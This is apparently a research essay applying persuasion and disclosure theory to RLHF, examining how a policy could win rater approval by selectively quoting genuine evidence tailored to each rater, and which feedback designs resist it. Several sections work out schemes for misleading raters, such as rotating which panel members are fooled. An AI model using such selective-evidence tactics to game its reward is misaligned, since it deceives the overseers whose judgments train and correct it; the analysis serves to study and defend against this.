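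Suppose products have grades from 1 to 5, all equally common. If no salesman disclosed his grade, buyers would expect a 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would gain by proving theirs. Buyers would then expect a silent salesman to have a grade from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so a salesman with a 3 would disclose too. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so a salesman with a 2 would also disclose. Buyers would therefore be right to assume that a silent salesman has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

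If Milgrom's result applied to quotations, a rater who saw nothing about patients dropping out of a migraine trial would assume that the dropout figures were terrible, so the policy would do better to quote them. But Milgrom points out that his result assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the data. A program that confirms a quotation's wording does not check whether anything was left out.

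Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so they cannot distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

The same uncertainty stops the unravelling among the salesmen. Suppose 30 per cent of them have no proof of their grade and have to stay silent. A salesman with a 1 can now hide among them, and so can one with a 2. Buyers who hear nothing expect a grade of

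$$\frac{0.3\times 3 + 0.7\times\frac{1+2}{5}}{0.3 + 0.7\times\frac{2}{5}} \approx 2.28$$

which is better than a 2 but worse than a 3, so the process stops there. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove for a broad range of preferences that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows.

Most raters who see two sentences from a trial report do not know whether the report gives dropout figures, or whether the policy found a follow-up study that contradicts it. A link to the full document would let them find out, but few people will read forty pages to judge two sentences.

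Limited space is a problem even when the buyer knows how much the salesman has left out. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. He reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the others are no better than the worst she has seen. Milgrom's buyers all agree on which facts are favourable, but raters often disagree, so the best two sentences to quote may differ from one rater to the next.

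A policy trained partly for accuracy may still select evidence in this way. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) studies a sender who wants both to inform and to persuade the receiver. If the sender cannot commit in advance to a rule for choosing what to send, even a small wish to persuade can greatly reduce how much the sender communicates.

### Winning voters who want opposite things

Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, gives the clearest account of what a sender can gain by telling different truths to different people. A challenger runs against the status quo. His platform is a number $x$ between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), which he knows and the voters do not. The status quo is 0. Each voter has a favourite position $v$, and in Titova's main illustration her gain from voting for the challenger instead of the status quo is

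$$-(x-v)^2 + v^2 = 2vx - x^2$$

If voters knew the platform, a left voter with $v = -0.2$ would approve any platform from −0.4 to 0, and a right voter with $v = 0.4$ would approve any from 0 to 0.8.

The challenger can send any message that is true of his platform. If $x = -0.3$, he may say only that it lies between −0.5 and 0. In a public campaign everyone gets the same message, while in a targeted campaign he knows the voters' favourite positions and can send each group its own message privately. He cares only about winning, which requires approval from a decisive coalition, a set of voters large enough to decide the election.

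Titova's first theorem concerns public campaigns. The challenger has no chance of winning if and only if no decisive coalition consists entirely of left voters or entirely of right voters. The formula above shows why. A voter's expected gain is

$$2v\,\mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[x^2]$$

The second term counts against the challenger unless the platform is certain to be 0. A left or right voter can therefore approve only if she expects a platform on her own side of 0. If voters start with the same beliefs and hear the same message, they expect the same platform, so left and right voters never both approve. Voters who like the status quo best ($v = 0$) never approve.

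By the second theorem, a targeted campaign has no chance of winning if and only if every decisive coalition includes a voter of this last kind. Under simple majority rule, the two theorems differ when the median voter prefers the status quo but voters like her fall short of a majority. The challenger then cannot win with public messages but can sometimes win with private ones.

In Titova's numerical example, every platform is equally likely, and the challenger needs the votes of both the left voters, at −0.2, and the right voters, at 0.4. He tells left voters whether his platform is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8.

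| | Left voters | Right voters |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite position | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Platforms they would approve if fully informed | −0.4 to 0 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Platforms the convincing message covers | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Average platform they expect after it | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Each message is just enough to win its group's approval, since the expected gain is $2(-0.2)(-0.1) - 0.04 = 0$ for left voters and $2(0.4)(0.2) - 0.16 = 0$ for right voters. The challenger wins whenever both messages are true, which is when his platform lies between −0.4 and 0.2. That interval covers 30 per cent of the possible platforms, whereas with public messages his chance of winning was zero. Whenever he wins with a platform other than exactly 0, one of the two groups has approved a platform it would have rejected if fully informed.

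More polarised voters are easier to win over, because people who are unhappier with the status quo will accept a wider range of alternatives. If the right voters' favourite position moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's chance rises to about 34 per cent, and the winning platforms shift to the left, away from the voters who became more extreme.

The unravelling argument fails here even though every voter knows that the challenger knows his platform. Milgrom's salesman sells more whenever the buyer's opinion of the product improves, so good news is always worth proving. But a voter only approves or rejects, so a challenger who already has her approval gains nothing by proving that his platform is even better than she thinks. Vague messages therefore remain believable. Voters learn more in some other equilibria, and the challenger's highest chance of winning in any equilibrium is 30 per cent.

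The challenger does not have to commit to a messaging rule to get this result. He chooses his messages after learning his platform, and Titova shows that he still does as well as a sender who could commit in advance to a private rule for each group. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) gives conditions under which the same is true with a single receiver. So when quotations have to be genuine, the doubt about whether a language model can commit to an evidence rule matters less, although voters in these persuasion models still have to understand how the sender chooses its messages.

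### One timetable and two raters

Suppose a town has changed its bus timetable without adding any buses, so every extra morning bus means one fewer in the evening. A policy answers yes to the question "Did the new timetable improve the service?" and quotes a sentence from the town's report as support. One rater travels in the morning and the other in the evening. Each approves the answer if she is at least 60 per cent sure that the service improved overall at the time she travels.

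Before seeing any evidence, both raters think there is a 40 per cent chance that the report finds a gain for mornings, a 40 per cent chance that it finds a gain for evenings, and a 20 per cent chance that it finds a mixture that cancels out.

The policy is quoting from a report with mixed findings. It shows the morning rater "Route 4 gained three buses before 9 a.m." and the evening rater "Route 7 gained three buses after 8 p.m." Both quotations are accurate and would pass any check against the source, but neither rater learns that the other route lost exactly what hers gained.

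Suppose that a report finding a gain for evenings contains no sentence about extra morning buses, and a report finding a gain for mornings contains none about extra evening buses. The morning rater's quotation then rules out an evening gain, so her probability that mornings improved rises from 40 per cent to $0.4/(0.4+0.2)$, or 67 per cent, and she approves. The evening rater reasons in the same way. It is reasonable for each rater to approve, because two thirds of the answers she approves under this rule are right for her.

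If both raters see the same evidence, they can never both approve, because their two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. With a mixed report, the policy can get approval from at most one of them, for example by showing both raters the sentence about Route 4.

| What the report finds | Chance | Who approves if both see the same quotation | Who approves if each sees her own |
|---|---|---|---|
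| A gain for mornings | 40% | Morning rater | Morning rater |
| A mixture that cancels out | 20% | Morning rater | Both |
| A gain for evenings | 40% | Evening rater | Evening rater |

The raters could protect themselves by insisting on the total for the whole town. The policy could quote that total whenever mornings gained overall, so leaving it out would reveal that the report was mixed. But the policy already wins approval by quoting a single route, so it gains nothing by quoting totals unless raters demand them.

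### What checking the quotations changes

If the policy could invent quotations, the morning rater would learn nothing from the sentence about Route 4, because she would know that the policy could produce one like it for any report. Her probability would stay at 40 per cent, and she would reject the answer. The check rules out invented quotations, which makes the real one believable and allows the tailoring to work.

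Titova finds the same contrast. If the challenger's ads were cheap talk, claims that nobody can verify, targeting could not win him an election that he would lose in public. To persuade voters with opposing preferences, he needs selective evidence or facts that they can easily verify. Senders in cheap-talk models often prefer to speak publicly. In the bus example, telling both raters without evidence that mornings gained would win one and lose the other. The opposite claim would have the reverse effect, so the policy would have no reason to lie. Titova notes an exception when a platform has several dimensions and the sender talks to different voters about different ones.

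This is not an argument against checking quotations. The next table compares four arrangements for the bus example.

| What the raters see | Average approval | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Private claims that nobody can check | 0% | 60% |
| Genuine quotations chosen for each rater | 60% | 80% |
| The same genuine quotation for both | 50% | 90% |
| The whole report | 40% | 100% |

Checking raises the raters' accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent even though the policy tailors its quotations. Tailoring still doubles their errors compared with shared quotations, and it also wins the most approval.

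### Where raters differ from voters

The policy closely resembles Titova's challenger in several respects. It has read a document that the rater has not, it may know or guess what she wants, and raters don't normally see what the others were shown.

The main difference is that voters choose one winner together, while developers usually count each rater's score separately. The challenger gains nothing from the left voters' approval unless the right voters approve too, which is why targeting raises his chance of winning from zero to 30 per cent. A policy gets some reward even if only one rater approves, so it can already gain from showing both raters the same evidence. In the bus example, targeting raises average approval only from 50 to 60 per cent, although the chance that both raters approve rises from zero to 20 per cent. Titova's theorems are therefore a poor guide to how much a policy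 would gain from targeting in training. They apply more directly if an answer needs the approval of a whole panel.

Separate scoring also removes a protection that some voters have. When the challenger in Titova's example wins, his platform averages −0.1, which leaves the right voters worse off than the status quo. They approved him because their message also covered platforms between 0.2 and 0.8, which they like on the whole, but the left voters reject him on those platforms and he loses. A right voter who cared only about the result would realise that her vote matters only if the left voters also approve, so she would reject him. Titova shows that if all voters reason this way, his chance of winning falls back to zero, although he can still win if they care even slightly about expressing their own preference. A rater's score counts whatever other raters do, so she doesn't have this reason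 to think about what they saw.

Competition may protect voters too. In *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, Schipper and Woo (2019) model rival candidates who target voters with messages that may be vague but not false. They find that elections turn out as if voters were fully informed, but give examples where this fails because competition is lacking or voters' reasoning is limited. When a user reads one answer from one policy, there is no rival policy to point out what the answer omitted.

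*Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) presents a model closer to separate scoring. An offer has two attributes, and the receiver values it at the sum of what each is worth to her. The sender can show her only one attribute. It shows the one she will like better if it knows her preferences, and otherwise picks one at random.

Suppose each attribute is worth between 0 and 1 to her, with all values equally likely, and she accepts if she expects a total of at least 1.2. If she sees a random attribute, she accepts 30 per cent of offers. If the sender shows her the more valuable attribute and she knows it, she assumes that the hidden one is worth less, and she accepts 36 per cent. Her average gain, counting rejected offers as zero, rises from 0.045 to 0.056, because she can infer something about the hidden attribute from the sender's choice. If she does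 not realise that the sender is selecting, she accepts 51 per cent. She expects an average gain of 0.081 but gets 0.045, the same as with a random attribute.

Choosing a true fact to suit the person can thus help her if she allows for the selection. It can even hurt the sender. If she needed a total of only 0.6, she would accept 90 per cent of offers with random disclosure but 84 per cent with selection she knew about. The sender would like to promise not to select, but Hoffmann and colleagues show that it would always have an incentive to do so secretly. Training gives a policy the same incentive as long as raters have not realised that it is selecting facts.

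Raters may also disagree before they see any evidence, whereas Titova's voters share a prior. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) studies a sender and receiver with different priors, where the sender dislikes it when the receiver perceives a disagreement between them. The sender discloses only part of what it knows, and what it discloses tends to confirm the prior of whichever of the two is more confident. A policy rewarded for seeming to agree with a confident user would have a similar incentive to choose quotations that confirm the user's prior.

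### Publishing every message

Titova's remedy is to publish every ad a campaign sends. If left and right voters see each other's messages, they have the same information, and targeting works no better than a public campaign. In the numerical example, a right voter who saw the message sent to left voters would learn that the platform is between −0.4 and 0.2 and would reject it.

A developer could enforce the equivalent for raters in training by showing each of them the quotations that the others received. The morning rater would see the sentence about Route 7 beside the one about Route 4 and realise that the report was mixed. The policy could then no longer keep its audiences apart, so its best option would be to return to one quotation for everyone, and average approval would fall from 60 to 50 per cent.

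Tailored messages have to be published before people decide. The public saw 1,433 of the Vote Leave campaign's targeted ads only after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and Facebook gave them to a parliamentary committee only in July 2018. A rater who sees the quotations shown to other raters only after submitting her score has already rewarded the policy, though she may be more careful next time.

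Publication also does not force the policy to quote everything. Titova accepts that voters with the same incomplete information may still make individual mistakes, but argues that a shared belief is enough for them to choose correctly as a group. Raters who score separately make no group choice, so their individual mistakes remain. In the bus example, the morning rater still approves the answer when the report is mixed, even if all raters see the same quotations.

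## When knowing the rater's type gains the policy nothing

If every message is published, the policy has a single audience and gains nothing from tailoring. In some other settings, the policy could show each rater different evidence but would win no more approval by doing so. Titova lists three such results, for receivers with private information about themselves, for groups that must agree unanimously, and for receivers who compete with each other.

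### Asking raters for their type

If the policy cannot infer whether a rater is sceptical or credulous, it has to ask her. It could then offer a menu, with one rule for what evidence to show raters who say they are sceptical and another for those who say they are credulous. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) prove that, under certain conditions, a single rule for everyone can achieve anything such a menu can.

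The 2016 working paper of the same title sets out the conditions. The receiver, here the rater, approves or rejects an answer of quality $\omega$ between 0 and 1. A rater of type $r$ gets $\omega - r$ from approving and 0 from rejecting. The policy gets 1 if she approves and may also put some weight on her payoff. Quality is independent of type, everyone has the same prior about quality, and raters know how each rule on the menu works.

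The proof starts from the rater's choice. Whichever rule she picks, and however she responds to the evidence, her expected payoff has the form

$$A - B\,r$$

where $B$ is how often she approves and $A$ is the average quality of all answers, counting rejected ones as zero. This is a straight line in $r$. Each rater picks the line that is highest at her own type, so the payoffs across all types form a convex curve. The curve cannot fall below what she would get with no evidence or rise above what she would get with full disclosure. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single evidence rule can produce any convex curve between those two limits. The slope of the curve is minus the approval rate, so two schemes with the same curve also win the same approvals, except from raters who are indifferent.

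With two states, the theorem also covers raters with different priors, because they behave like raters who share a prior and differ in strictness. Suppose the raters in the half-and-half pool have priors of 0.2 and 0.4, and 30 per cent of answers are right. Each rater gains 1 from approving a right answer and loses 1 from approving a wrong one. A rater with prior $p$ who approves whenever she sees convincing evidence has an expected payoff of $p - (1-p)\,q$.

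| | Sceptics' rule ($q = 0.25$) | Credulous raters' rule ($q = 2/3$) |
|---|---|---|
| What a sceptic expects | 0 | 0 (she rejects everything) |
| What a credulous rater expects | 0.25 | 0 |
| What a credulous rater actually gets on average | 0.125 | −0.167 |

A credulous rater who understands the menu will therefore claim to be a sceptic, and she will be right to do so even though her prior is too high.

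The policy could make the sceptics' option worse to prevent this. Suppose it shows sceptics convincing evidence for only half of the right answers and an eighth of the wrong ones. A credulous rater expects 0.125 from that option, so she will tell the truth if her own rule gives her at least as much, which allows a $q$ of up to 0.46. Credulous raters then approve 62 per cent of answers, but sceptics approve only 24 per cent, and the mean is 42.9 per cent. Making the sceptics' option still worse always loses more approvals from sceptics than it gains from credulous raters. The best truthful menu gives both types the sceptics' rule, with the public result of 47.5 per cent.

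A policy that infers the rater's type reaches 62.1 per cent because it does not give her this choice. She could still try to pass for a sceptic by writing sceptical prompts, but only if she knew which phrases the policy responded to.

Kolotilin and colleagues apply their theorem to a government that censors the media. The government's best policy is to shut down the outlets most critical of it. It would gain nothing more by limiting each reader to one outlet of her choice and forbidding readers to talk to one another. Readers choose the outlet that is most useful to them, just as the credulous rater chooses the sceptics' evidence.

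### Star ratings and disagreements with more than two states

The theorem fails if the receiver has more than two actions. Kolotilin and colleagues show this with an example that also works for star ratings. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and raters give zero, one or two stars. Strict raters give the first star if they expect a quality of at least 0.5 and the second if they expect at least 0.8. Lenient raters have cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.7. A rater's payoff from each star is the quality minus that star's cut-off. Half the raters are strict, and the policy is rewarded only for two-star ratings.

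The best single rule tells everyone whether the quality is above 0.6. If it is, they expect 0.8, so both types give two stars to 40 per cent of answers. A menu can improve on this:

| | What the option reveals | Answers that get two stars |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient raters' option | Whether quality is above 0.56, and whether it is between 0.4 and 0.5 | 44% |
| Strict raters' option | Whether quality is above 0.6, and whether it is between 0.56 and 0.6 | 40% |

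Lenient raters choose the first option because it identifies mediocre answers that deserve one star from them. They gain slightly more from this than they lose by giving two stars to answers between 0.56 and 0.6. Strict raters have no use for the information and are indifferent between the options. The mean rises to 42 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the policy were given every rater's type. Asking therefore recovers some of the gain from tailoring, because a scale with more than two grades lets the policy offset weaker evidence about one grade with useful information about another.

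The theorem can also fail with only two actions if the receiver's payoff is not linear in the state, as in the bus timetable example. The morning rater approves if she is at least 60 per cent sure that mornings improved, which fits a gain of 2 if she is right and a loss of 3 if she is wrong. A mixed report is as bad for her as a loss of morning buses, so her payoff is not linear in the number of buses that mornings gained.

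With the quotations described earlier, she would lie about when she travels. Her own quotation about Route 4 gives her an expected payoff of $0.4 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$. If she asked for the evening rater's evidence instead, she would see the quotation about Route 7 whenever evenings gained or the report was mixed. She could infer from its absence that mornings had gained, which would raise her expected payoff to 0.8. If both raters did this, each would approve only when her own service had improved, which happens 40 per cent of the time.

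But if the policy is not restricted to genuine quotations, another menu does much better. It shows the morning rater convincing evidence whenever mornings gained, and also for two thirds of the reports where evenings gained. It treats the evening rater the same way, with mornings and evenings swapped. Convincing evidence leaves each rater exactly 60 per cent sure, so she approves whenever she sees it, which is 66.7 per cent of the time. She no longer gains by lying about her type, because the other rater's evidence leaves her 40 per cent sure whatever it shows. The best public rule gets approval only 50 per cent of the time.

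Different priors raise the same difficulty when there are more than two states. A rater's prior can then be rewritten as a weight on her payoff in each state, and the weighted payoffs may not be linear. Self-reporting therefore reliably protects raters in the simple right-or-wrong model, but not when they disagree about a range of possible findings.

### How a panel's approvals are combined

So far, the policy has been rewarded for mean approval, but a developer could instead have several people judge each answer and combine their verdicts differently. Suppose 30 per cent of answers are right, and a panel has two sceptics whose prior probability that an answer is right is 0.2 and one credulous rater whose prior is 0.4. Each rater approves an answer when the evidence she sees raises that probability to at least 1/2. The table shows the best the policy can do when everyone sees the same evidence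 and when it chooses evidence for each rater separately.

| What the policy is rewarded for | Same evidence for all | Evidence chosen for each rater |
|---|---|---|
| Mean approval | 47.5% | 57.2% |
| Approval by at least one member | 76.7% | 100% |
| Approval by a majority | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Approval by all three | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Approval rate of the least satisfied group | 47.5% | 47.5% |

If approval must be unanimous, the panel cannot approve more often than its most sceptical member, who approves at most 47.5 per cent of answers. Adding a fourth member with a prior of 0.1 would lower that maximum to 37.8 per cent.

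In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) prove a broader result for voters who may care about different aspects of a project. The sender's best scheme leaves the most demanding voters indifferent between approving and rejecting, while more lenient voters benefit from their presence. If all voters' aspects are always good or bad together, the sender does exactly as well as it would if it had to persuade only the most demanding voter.

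Bardhi and Guo also show that the sender loses nothing if voters see each other's recommendations. A voter's approval matters only if everybody else approves too, so a voter who thinks about this already assumes that the others received favourable recommendations, and seeing them would not change her decision.

Raters who do not reason in this way are still protected in the panel above, because all three want right answers approved and wrong ones rejected, but they are not protected if they want different things. In the bus example, giving each rater her own quotation raised the chance of both approving from zero to 20 per cent. Requiring unanimity then creates an incentive to tailor, unless each rater considers what the other's approval implies.

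### Rewarding the least satisfied group

The last row of the table corresponds to MaxMin-RLHF (2024), which fits a separate reward for each of several groups and trains the policy to maximise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) applies a similar worst-group objective to DPO.

In the example, the lowest approval rate can be no higher than the sceptics' maximum of 47.5 per cent, which the public rule $q = 0.25$ reaches. This result does not depend on how many sceptics there are. In a pool that is 70 per cent credulous, the public rule with the highest mean approval is $q = 2/3$, but the sceptics reject it, so the lowest approval rate falls to zero. A policy trained to maximise the lowest approval rate would therefore stay with $q = 0.25$.

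But the minimum, like unanimity, removes the reward for tailoring without penalising it. A policy that shows credulous raters convincing evidence for two thirds of wrong answers, and sceptics for only a quarter, also has a lowest approval rate of 47.5 per cent. If the starting policy already does this, training does not discourage it.

Maximising the lowest group's average reward can still favour tailoring when groups prefer opposite evidence. In the migraine example, the blind policy gives both groups an average reward of 0. The policy that shows each group its favourite passage 88 per cent of the time gives both an average of 0.76, so the lowest group's reward rises by the same amount as the mean.

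Comparing groups is also harder with fitted rewards than with approval rates. Adding a constant to every reward in one group doesn't change that group's predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as the least satisfied. The minimum across groups is meaningful only if the developer sets a common zero and scale.

### Why majority rule rewards private evidence

A majority needs the approval of only two of the three members, so the policy can fool different pairs on different answers. It shows convincing evidence to the first sceptic and the credulous rater for a quarter of wrong answers, and to the second sceptic and the credulous rater for another quarter. Each sceptic sees convincing evidence for only 25 per cent of wrong answers, few enough that it still persuades them, but half of all wrong answers pass. With the right answers included, the majority approves $0.3 + 0.7 \times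 0.5 = 65$ per cent of answers.

Even a panel of identical raters is vulnerable. With three sceptics, the policy can rotate which two it fools and pass 37.5 per cent of wrong answers, which raises majority approval from 47.5 to 56.3 per cent. Each member still approves only 47.5 per cent of answers, so checking individual approval rates would not reveal the scheme. The policy must coordinate which pair it fools, because deciding independently at random whether to fool each rater would pass fewer wrong answers than shared evidence does.

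*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) describes the same device. The sender's best scheme creates several winning coalitions, and a voter who belongs to more than one cannot tell from her private signal which has formed.

The scheme above would fail if raters thought about when their votes matter. When an answer is right, all three members see convincing evidence, so one vote never decides the outcome. A vote is decisive only when exactly two members are convinced, which happens only when the answer is wrong. A rater who cared about the panel's verdict should therefore reject even when her own evidence looks convincing. *Persuading Strategic Voters* finds more generally that private messages help the sender if receivers vote sincerely, but that the sender's best scheme then makes sincere voting a mistake for every receiver.

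Strategic reasoning does not solve the problem, though, because the policy can exploit it too. Suppose the panel has three sceptics who care only about its verdict, and the policy nearly always shows all three convincing evidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. In 1 per cent of cases where the answer is right, and 0.01 per cent where it is wrong, it shows such evidence to only two of them. A member's vote matters only in those rare cases, and there the odds are

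$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.0001} = 25$$

to 1 that the answer is right. She does best to approve, so the panel passes every answer. Bardhi and Guo prove that a sender who can condition each voter's evidence on everybody's situation can get arbitrarily close to certain approval under any rule short of unanimity.

Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Pivotal persuasion*, study a majority vote in which voting for the sender's preferred action has a personal cost. This cost limits the trick, because a voter who is almost never decisive has a reason to vote against the action. The sender still gains by communicating privately, and under its best scheme voters with lower costs are more likely than others to support the action when it is the wrong choice. Similarly, in the panel of three, the credulous rater is fooled by half of wrong answers and each sceptic by a quarter. The 2018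 working-paper version adds that the sender cannot guarantee adoption if no voter, deciding alone, would support the action without being persuaded.

Few annotators are likely to calculate when their vote is decisive, so the sincere case is more realistic for language models. In that case, majority rule rewards tailoring more than mean approval does.

### Raters who compare notes

If the three members of the panel pooled all their evidence before voting, they would face public persuasion, and majority approval could not exceed 47.5 per cent. Sharing only some of the evidence gives a much weaker guarantee. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies receivers who each see some of the sender's communication channels, and proves that the sender can achieve everything it could with fully private messages unless some receiver sees every channel that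 another receiver sees.

The proof uses an idea from secret sharing in cryptography. Suppose there are three channels. Rater A sees channels 1 and 2, B sees 2 and 3, and C sees 1 and 3. To tell A alone whether to approve, the sender puts a random digit, 0 or 1, on channel 1. On channel 2 it puts the same digit for "approve" and the other digit for "reject". A learns the message by comparing the two digits. B and C each see only one of them, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever message was sent.

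Quotations from a trial report are poorly suited to such a code, because a rater reads them for their content and would normally learn something from seeing some of another rater's quotations. The theorem is better read as a warning that overlap alone does not guarantee protection than as a prediction that policies will hide evidence this way.

Letting raters talk to each other may not be enough either. Bardhi and Guo consider voters who make public announcements before voting. They note that there is always an equilibrium in which the announcements carry no information and each voter votes according to her private signal. If the voters would all agree after pooling their information, there is also an equilibrium with honest announcements. Showing raters each other's evidence avoids relying on what they choose to report.

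### Raters who compete

Asseyer and Ravindran (2025), in *Information Design with Competing Receivers*, study a sender who informs several bidders and accepts at most one of their offers. If the sender's preferences over offers do not depend on the state, the sender gains nothing from private information.

The argument replaces any private scheme with a public announcement of the bid that would have won. The winning bidder is still willing to make that bid, because it was already profitable on average in the cases where the sender accepted it. Rival bids stop the winner from offering less. If the announcement leads someone to make an offer that the sender prefers, the sender does better still.

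In one of their examples, a project is good with probability one third. The first firm's bid is worth 2 to the sender and the second firm's is worth 1. Both firms would profit from a good project and lose money on a bad one, and neither would bid without information. If only the second firm learns whether the project is good, it bids for good projects and the sender gets an average of one third. If both firms learn this, the first firm also bids for good projects, and the sender's average rises to two thirds.

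The result can fail if the sender's preferences depend on the state. The sender may then want to give some bidders private information so that those bidders adapt their offers and put more pressure on the others.

Raters, unlike bidders, do not compete with each other, and they do not usually bear the consequences of approving a wrong answer. A bidder who loses gets nothing, and the winner is bound by the offer. Counting only the most favourable rating would therefore have the opposite effect to accepting the best bid, although the two rules look a little alike. In the panel of three, the policy could make sure that every wrong answer fooled at least one member, and all its answers would pass.

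### Which conditions hold when developers collect feedback

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have two actions, as the theorem on self-reports requires, but they rarely choose an evidence rule. A user might describe herself in a profile, as Li and colleagues' P-RLHF allows, without knowing how the description will change the evidence she sees. The theorem applies only if she knows this and the policy uses nothing else it could infer from her prompts and stored conversations.

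Unanimity requires several people to judge the same answer. Developers can arrange this with paid annotators, but a user normally judges her answer alone. Maximising the average reward from the least satisfied group is possible with both annotators and users, because it compares averages across many answers. However, the developer first has to sort people into groups, and if a group mixes sceptical and credulous raters, its average hides the difference between them.

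Raters seldom see what others were shown, and they do not compete. Standard training adds up their separate rewards, so the policy gains by tailoring its responses to each rater. The exception is when the developer assigns annotators at random to other people's prompts, because the policy then has no information about the annotators.

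## Telling tailored help from tailored persuasion

Some of the tailoring that training rewards is what people want. For example, a nurse and a patient who ask about the same drug need different explanations. A developer who wants to stop rewarding tailored persuasion without losing this kind of help needs a way to tell the two apart.

### What can vary from person to person

Language and level of detail are the simplest things to adapt. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) adapts only these, rewriting a fact-check's explanation for a particular reader while keeping the verdict and evidence fixed. One version opens with the verdict and gives the shortest sufficient support, and another uses plain language. All versions must pass a fidelity check before a simulated reader picks one, so the choice should reflect only presentation.

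An answer can also vary with the values that bear on a recommendation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the example of persuading people to take the train instead of driving by stressing speed to those in a hurry and the smaller carbon footprint to those worried about the climate. They see little harm in this. But the adviser in the example has already settled on the train and uses people's values only to choose which reason to give. Those values would matter more if different ones would have led to a different recommendation.

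*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested the weaker kind of adaptation. The researchers chose in advance which ranking of three comparable stocks an AI adviser would argue for, so participants' values could affect only the arguments. Fitting the framing and emphasis to participants' values and demographic profiles moved them towards the assigned ranking, even though the underlying evidence stayed the same.

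Third, the answer can address different doubts. One patient worries about side effects, while another suspects that the manufacturer paid for the trial. Fourth, the policy can show or withhold different evidence on a factual question, such as giving one rater the trial statistics and another a doctor's account.

Answering someone's doubts is hard to distinguish from selecting the evidence she sees. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, point out that people normally use what they know about a listener to choose what to tell her and how to order the evidence. A doctor does this when she addresses a patient's real worry, and so does a salesman when he leaves out the running costs.

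Existing definitions do not settle how to tell tailored help from tailored persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. True quotations chosen to win approval could meet that definition. They rank personalisation as the least risky mechanism of persuasion and list cherry-picking under a riskier one, but tailored persuasion combines the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes understating an option's disadvantages in its opening list of tactics, and a selection of accurate quotations can understate them.

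### Four hard cases

Consider four cases:

- A nurse and a lay patient ask about one drug. The nurse gets dosing figures and the patient gets a plain summary.
- A woman doubts that a vaccine is safe because she thinks the trials were too short. The policy shows her accurate evidence from long-term follow-up.
- A candidate once voted to raise fuel tax and later voted to cut it. The policy quotes the first vote to a voter who supports the tax and the second to a voter who opposes it.
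- A religious user asks whether it would be wrong to take her father off life support. The policy draws on her religious tradition, although it would have given a secular user secular arguments.

The first two look like help and the third like tailored persuasion. The fourth is mixed, because the moral reasoning may reasonably reflect the user's faith, but the doctors' prognosis should not. The table applies three possible criteria. Under each, a "no" would be a sign of tailored persuasion.

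| Case | Would another rater get the same evidence? | Would the rater still approve after seeing what others saw? | Does the rater end with more accurate beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and lay patient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine sceptic | No | Probably | Yes |
| Two voters | No | No, if they see what it implies | Depends on the comparison |
| Religious user | No | Probably | Unclear on the moral question |

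### Would another rater get the same evidence?

Taken literally, all four cases fail this criterion. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix that suits the nurse and the patient. Every user should receive a "factual floor" of core medical facts whenever they are relevant, while the tone, vocabulary and level of detail can vary. The nurse can have her dosing figures as long as both users learn about the main risks.

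Yousefi and colleagues' audit of advice on quitting smoking shows why the floor should apply to experts too. Five of the six models gave fewer facts to users who claimed expertise than to novices. They point out that a lung specialist who smokes may know that a drug exists without having looked into taking it himself.

A floor also needs exceptions, because some facts about a user change the right answer. Guidance on drugs for quitting smoking differs for teenagers and pregnant women, so giving everyone the same advice would be a mistake. But the exception affects what the model recommends more than what information it gives. Yousefi and colleagues note that a model can name a drug to a 16-year-old and explain why it is not the first choice at that age.

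Treating the vaccine sceptic's doubt as part of her question would fix the problem in her case. Anyone who raises the same doubt should get the same evidence, including any that supports the doubt. Banning such answers would lose a real benefit. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which tailored conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted two months.

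After these repairs, the case of the two voters still fails the criterion, as it should, because both asked the same question about the same candidate. For the religious user, the criterion can apply to the factual parts of the answer, including what her tradition teaches. If its authorities disagree about life support, a policy that quotes only the ones she will like is selecting evidence, just as it did for the voters.

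A policy that must give every rater the same core facts can still add one-sided material. For example, it could tell every rater the core facts about a drug, then add a moving story only for those who are persuaded by stories.

### Would the rater still approve?

The second criterion resembles the "hypothetical disclosure test" from political philosophy, which Dowding and colleagues propose as a measure of how manipulative an act of influence is. Applying the test here means checking whether a rater would still approve an answer if she could see the evidence that other raters received.

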